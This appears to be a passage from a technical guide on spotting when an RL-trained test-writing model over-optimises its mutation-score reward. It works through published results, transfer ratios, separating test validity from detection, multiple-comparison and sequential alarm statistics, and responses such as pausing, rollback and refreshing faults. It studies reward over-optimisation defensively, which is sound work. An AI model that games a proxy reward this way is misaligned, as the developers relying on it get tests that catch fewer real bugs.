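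An agent can score lower on unfamiliar faults than on familiar ones without having drifted. After the training described in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, the agent's tests rejected 91% of mutants from familiar operators, 84% of mutants from held-out operators, 79% of faults from a generator kept out of training, and 74% of wrong repairs from independent sources. The scores fell as the faults became less familiar, but the 74% was 12 points higher than before reinforcement learning, so the agent had improved on unfamiliar faults too.

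### Ockhamareto's scores on five fault sets

Huang and colleagues report enough results to calculate transfer ratios for Ockhamareto. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 10,500 Python library functions, with mutants generated by the tool cosmic-ray. The reward weights the mutation score at 0.8 and the share of correct tests at 0.2. A suite gets a bonus if no other suite in its group does at least as well with fewer tests, and each test gets extra credit for the mutants it is the first to kill. A baseline, which they call GRPO after the algorithm, omits the bonus and the extra credit.

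UnLeakedTestBench has new functions but the same kind of mutants as training, so its score can stand in for the training score. The table shows percentage-point gains over the untrained model, with up to five tests per suite.

| Fault set | Source of faults | Untrained score | Ockhamareto gain | τ | GRPO gain | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnLeakedTestBench | Mutants of library functions | 14.5% | +35.4 | – | +4.4 | – |
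| CodeContests | People's wrong submissions | 11.6% | +33.0 | 0.93 | −1.6 | −0.36 |
| HumanEval+ | Mutants of short exercises | 69.1% | +12.5 | 0.35 | +0.1 | 0.02 |
| MBPP+ | Mutants of short exercises | 58.5% | +9.3 | 0.26 | −0.6 | −0.14 |
| TestGenEval-Lite | Mutants of repository code | 16.6% | +6.5 | 0.18 | −3.0 | −0.68 |

The data don't firmly support any of the three conclusions they suggest at first sight: that Ockhamareto's skill transfers almost fully to human mistakes, that it transfers poorly to repository code, and that the plain GRPO run has drifted.

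Ockhamareto's lowest ratio comes from a set that also uses cosmic-ray mutants. The kind of fault can't explain the small gain there, so the programs probably do. They come from large projects such as Django, where a test has to deal with other parts of the project. CodeContests differs in both its programs and its source of faults, so its ratio can't show how much either change matters.

The starting scores also differ. On HumanEval+ the untrained model already killed 69.1% of the mutants, leaving little room to improve. Ockhamareto eliminated 40% of the remaining misses there and 41% on UnLeakedTestBench, so by that measure the gain transferred almost completely. But the ratio of the gains in log-odds is 0.39, close to the original 0.35. Because the conclusion depends on the scale, a developer should choose the scale before seeing the results.

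GRPO's negative ratios may be partly noise. The results don't include margins of error. On a set of 200 problems, for example, chance would typically move a score near 11% by about two points. Dividing by a training gain of only 4.4 points makes a small loss look large.

The main limitation of the scores is that they come from one checkpoint per run. The held-out score could have peaked halfway through training and then fallen, or it could still have been rising at the end. In one set of comparisons, Huang and colleagues picked each run's checkpoint by its peak mutation score. If they chose the main model's checkpoint the same way, its 35.4-point gain is somewhat inflated.

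### More valid tests or sharper ones

Part of Ockhamareto's gain comes from writing more valid tests rather than choosing better inputs. On UnLeakedTestBench, the share of tests that pass on the correct code rose from 27.6% to 68.8%. A test that fails on correct code can't detect a fault, so a model that only learned to write valid tests would score higher on every kind of fault.

For a single test, the two effects separate exactly:

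detection rate = V × S.

V is the share of tests that pass on the correct program, and S is the share of those valid tests that fail on the faulty one. If V rises from 40% to 70% while S falls from 30% to 20%, the detection rate, V × S, rises from 12% to 14% even though the valid tests have become less likely to catch a bug.

To compare whole suites, the developer can collect five valid tests per function from each checkpoint. This comparison is biased because a weak checkpoint's valid tests tend to be its simplest. Alternatively, the developer can keep each test's input and replace its expected answer with the correct program's output, as Code-A1 does during training. The score then measures only how well the checkpoint chooses inputs.

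Ockhamareto's published scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the improvement came from a larger share of valid tests. If the mutation score had risen in proportion to that share, it would have gone from 14.5% to 36.1%. It reached 49.9%, so the valid tests probably also became better at catching faults. On CodeContests, where the faults are human mistakes, the share of valid tests rose from 13.8% to 61.5%. The same calculation gives a score of 51.7%, more than the 44.6% the model achieved, so greater validity alone could account for the entire gain. But the calculation overstates the effect of validity, because a second valid test usually catches fewer new faults than the first.

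A comparison with MIST-RL, which Huang and colleagues retrained on the same base model, is more informative. The two models write valid tests at similar rates: 72.7% for MIST-RL and 68.8% for Ockhamareto on UnLeakedTestBench, and 64.1% and 61.5% on CodeContests. But Ockhamareto scores 18.6 points higher on the mutants and 12.2 points higher on the human mistakes. It writes fewer tests, and they are no more often valid, so its advantage must come mostly from tests that are better at catching faults. Its lead on human mistakes is about two-thirds as large as its lead on mutants, which is evidence against drift.

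The plain GRPO run looks more worrying. On repository code, its share of valid tests rose from 46.7% to 76.7%, but its mutation score fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. A developer who saw this change between two checkpoints should investigate, even though the three-point loss could be noise.

In *HarnessLLM*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained models to write harnesses, programs that generate inputs and check the outputs, and measured the two abilities separately. They tested the harnesses on faulty Codeforces solutions written by a model that had also supplied training bugs. During reinforcement learning, the share of harnesses with at least one input that exposes the bug rose from 82.5% to 91.8%, and the share that correctly detected the bug rose from 46.0% to 74.4%. If only the inputs had improved, the detection share would have reached about 51%, so most of its gain came from better checking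 of outputs.

On bugs from a model not used in training, the detection rate rose from 25.3% to 37.9%, a transfer ratio of 0.44. But those bugs were also harder to find, and the two sets contain only 100 and 84 programs. Liu and colleagues plot the detection rate on a validation set throughout training, but they compare bugs from familiar and unfamiliar sources only at the end.

### From scores to a decision

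The table assumes that the training score has clearly risen since the previous check.

| Held-out score | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Up, with a steady transfer ratio | The gains carry over | Rule out leakage and continue |
| Up, with a shrinking ratio | Slower transfer | Continue, but score checkpoints more often |
| Flat, with a narrow interval | Plateau | Make the checks below; if they find nothing, treat it as drift |
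| Flat or down, with a wide interval | Too little data to tell | Add faults or repeat the runs |
| Down, with an interval that excludes zero | Fall | Pause training and make the checks below |

How narrow the interval needs to be depends on the gain the developer expected. If the training score has risen by 10 points, and the ratio of held-out gain to training gain was 0.5 earlier in the run, continued transfer would add about five points to the held-out score. An interval from −2 to +2 rules that out, but one from −4 to +6 does not. At a detection rate near 50%, an interval of ±2 points requires about 2,400 independent faults, while the 318 Defects4J methods give ±5.5 points at best. A developer using the existing bug collections can therefore detect a large fall in the held-out score but will have difficulty confirming a plateau.

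Five explanations need ruling out before the developer concludes that the generator has drifted.

1. **Noise.** Run both checkpoints again and average the results. Calculate the margin of error by function or project.
2. **A harder batch.** If the faults have changed since the last check, see how much the reference generator's score moved between the two batches.
3. **Invalid tests.** Compare V and S at the two checkpoints. If only V has fallen, the generator is making more mistakes about correct behaviour. This is a real loss for users, but the remedy is a stronger reward for correct tests rather than different faults.
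4. **A ceiling.** If 30 of 100 held-out faults are unreachable and the generator already catches 66, its score can rise by at most four points. Rescore the checkpoints on harder faults that are still feasible to detect.
5. **Leakage.** Compare old bugs with recent ones. Leakage usually hides drift by keeping the held-out score high, which is why the first row of the table mentions it. It can also imitate drift if the starting model had memorised some tests and training made it less likely to reproduce them.

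If the loss remains after these checks, the developer should identify which faults the earlier checkpoint caught and the later one misses. A loss spread over many projects but concentrated in one kind of bug, such as changes to the caller's data, is consistent with the reward having trained the generator to stop writing the tests that catch that kind of bug. This step should come last because bugs the developer has examined individually can no longer serve as held-out faults.

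### Checking many times

A training run may have dozens of checkpoints, and each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Comparisons against the same starting checkpoint aren't independent, because they share the random error in its score. If each pair of comparisons has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 42%, which is still far too high.

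The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests uses a level of 0.25%. The overall chance of a false alarm is then at most 5%, however the tests are correlated. In the sample-size formula given earlier, 1.96 becomes 3.02, and the number of faults needed to detect a five-point loss rises from about 783 to about 1,490. With a fixed set of 318 independent faults, the smallest detectable loss rises from 7.8 to 10.8 points.

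A two-stage check requires less testing. The developer tests every checkpoint at the 5% level and, after an alarm, repeats the test at the same level on a separate set of faults. If nothing has changed, the second set is needed in only about one round in 20, and both tests raise an alarm in only 0.25% of rounds, so the chance of a false alarm over 20 rounds again stays below 5%. However, a real loss is easier to miss because both tests must detect it. If each has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that both do is 64%.

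Sequential methods let the developer look at the scores as often as they like. One of them works like a series of bets. The developer freezes a checkpoint as the reference and starts with an imaginary pot of 1. The pot grows by 20% for each new fault that only the reference catches and shrinks by 20% for each one that only the current checkpoint catches. The pot stays the same when both catch a fault or both miss it. The developer raises the alarm if the pot reaches 20. If training has changed nothing, the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely, so the bets are fair and the pot has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

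Suppose each monthly batch has 200 faults and the share that the current checkpoint catches has fallen by five percentage points. In a typical batch, the reference alone catches 30 faults and the current checkpoint alone catches 20. Such a batch multiplies the pot by 1.2³⁰ × 0.8²⁰, or about 2.7, so three of them bring it to 20. By chance, some alarms will come earlier and others much later.

The guarantee depends on how the developer places the bets. Each comparison needs new faults, or at least fresh runs of both models, because if the developer reuses the reference's old results, the same chance variation will affect more than one bet. Mutants in the same function should count as one bet, decided by which model kills more of them.

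The method is also slow to detect a loss that begins late. In a typical monthly batch with no change, the pot shrinks to about 0.36 of its size, so after six such months almost nothing is left. The developer can avoid this by splitting the original 1 into 20 equal pots and starting a new one each month, with the alarm still set at a total of 20. There is then a fresh pot when a late loss begins, though that pot has to grow 400-fold to raise the alarm alone.

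### Responding to an alarm

The developer can pause training, roll back to an earlier checkpoint or change the reward. Pausing is the least disruptive first step, since training can resume from the saved checkpoint if the alarm is false.

If the checkpoint with the highest held-out score is chosen for rollback, that score needs confirming on separate faults, because selection has probably inflated it. Rolling back slightly too far does little harm, since over-optimisation curves are nearly flat around the peak. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true score peaks at d = 2.7, and at d = 2 it is only 4% below its maximum.

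Developers often restrain training with a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early. They warn that the result may depend on their settings, but a developer shouldn't assume that a penalty makes it safe to continue training.

Of the three responses, only changing the reward could let the generator keep improving. More mutants from the same operators are unlikely to help much, since the generator has already learned to kill them. Adding different kinds of fault is more promising. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, the training faults came from both mutation operators and a language model, and training on the operators' faults alone gave worse repairs and less reliable tests. In a separate experiment, penalizing assertions that reject correct programs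 raised the agent's performance from 74% to 78% on faults from other generators.

The training faults can also change as the model improves. *ATGen* replaces its original bugs with new ones that the current test generator fails to catch. Its code generator is given only the problem description, so that the bugs are its own mistakes and therefore realistic. Gao and colleagues calculate that refreshing a proxy during training should add β·d·log k to the final true score, where k is the number of rounds. In the example, two rounds would raise the score at d = 5 from 0.98 to 2.71. They derived this from simplifying assumptions and didn't test it, so the developer still has to measure whether the new reward works.

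Adding the held-out faults to the reward will almost certainly restore the generator's score on them, but that score will no longer show whether the generator can catch bugs it wasn't trained on. The same applies to similar faults. Once the generator is rewarded for catching statement-deletion mutants, new statement deletions in other programs also count as training faults, and the developer needs to withhold another kind. Human-written bugs are harder to replace because collecting new ones can take months. It is better to work out what kind of mistake the generator misses, create artificial faults of that kind in unrelated projects, and reward the generator for catching those. The developer can then use bugs that nobody consulted while designing the new reward to check whether the change helped.
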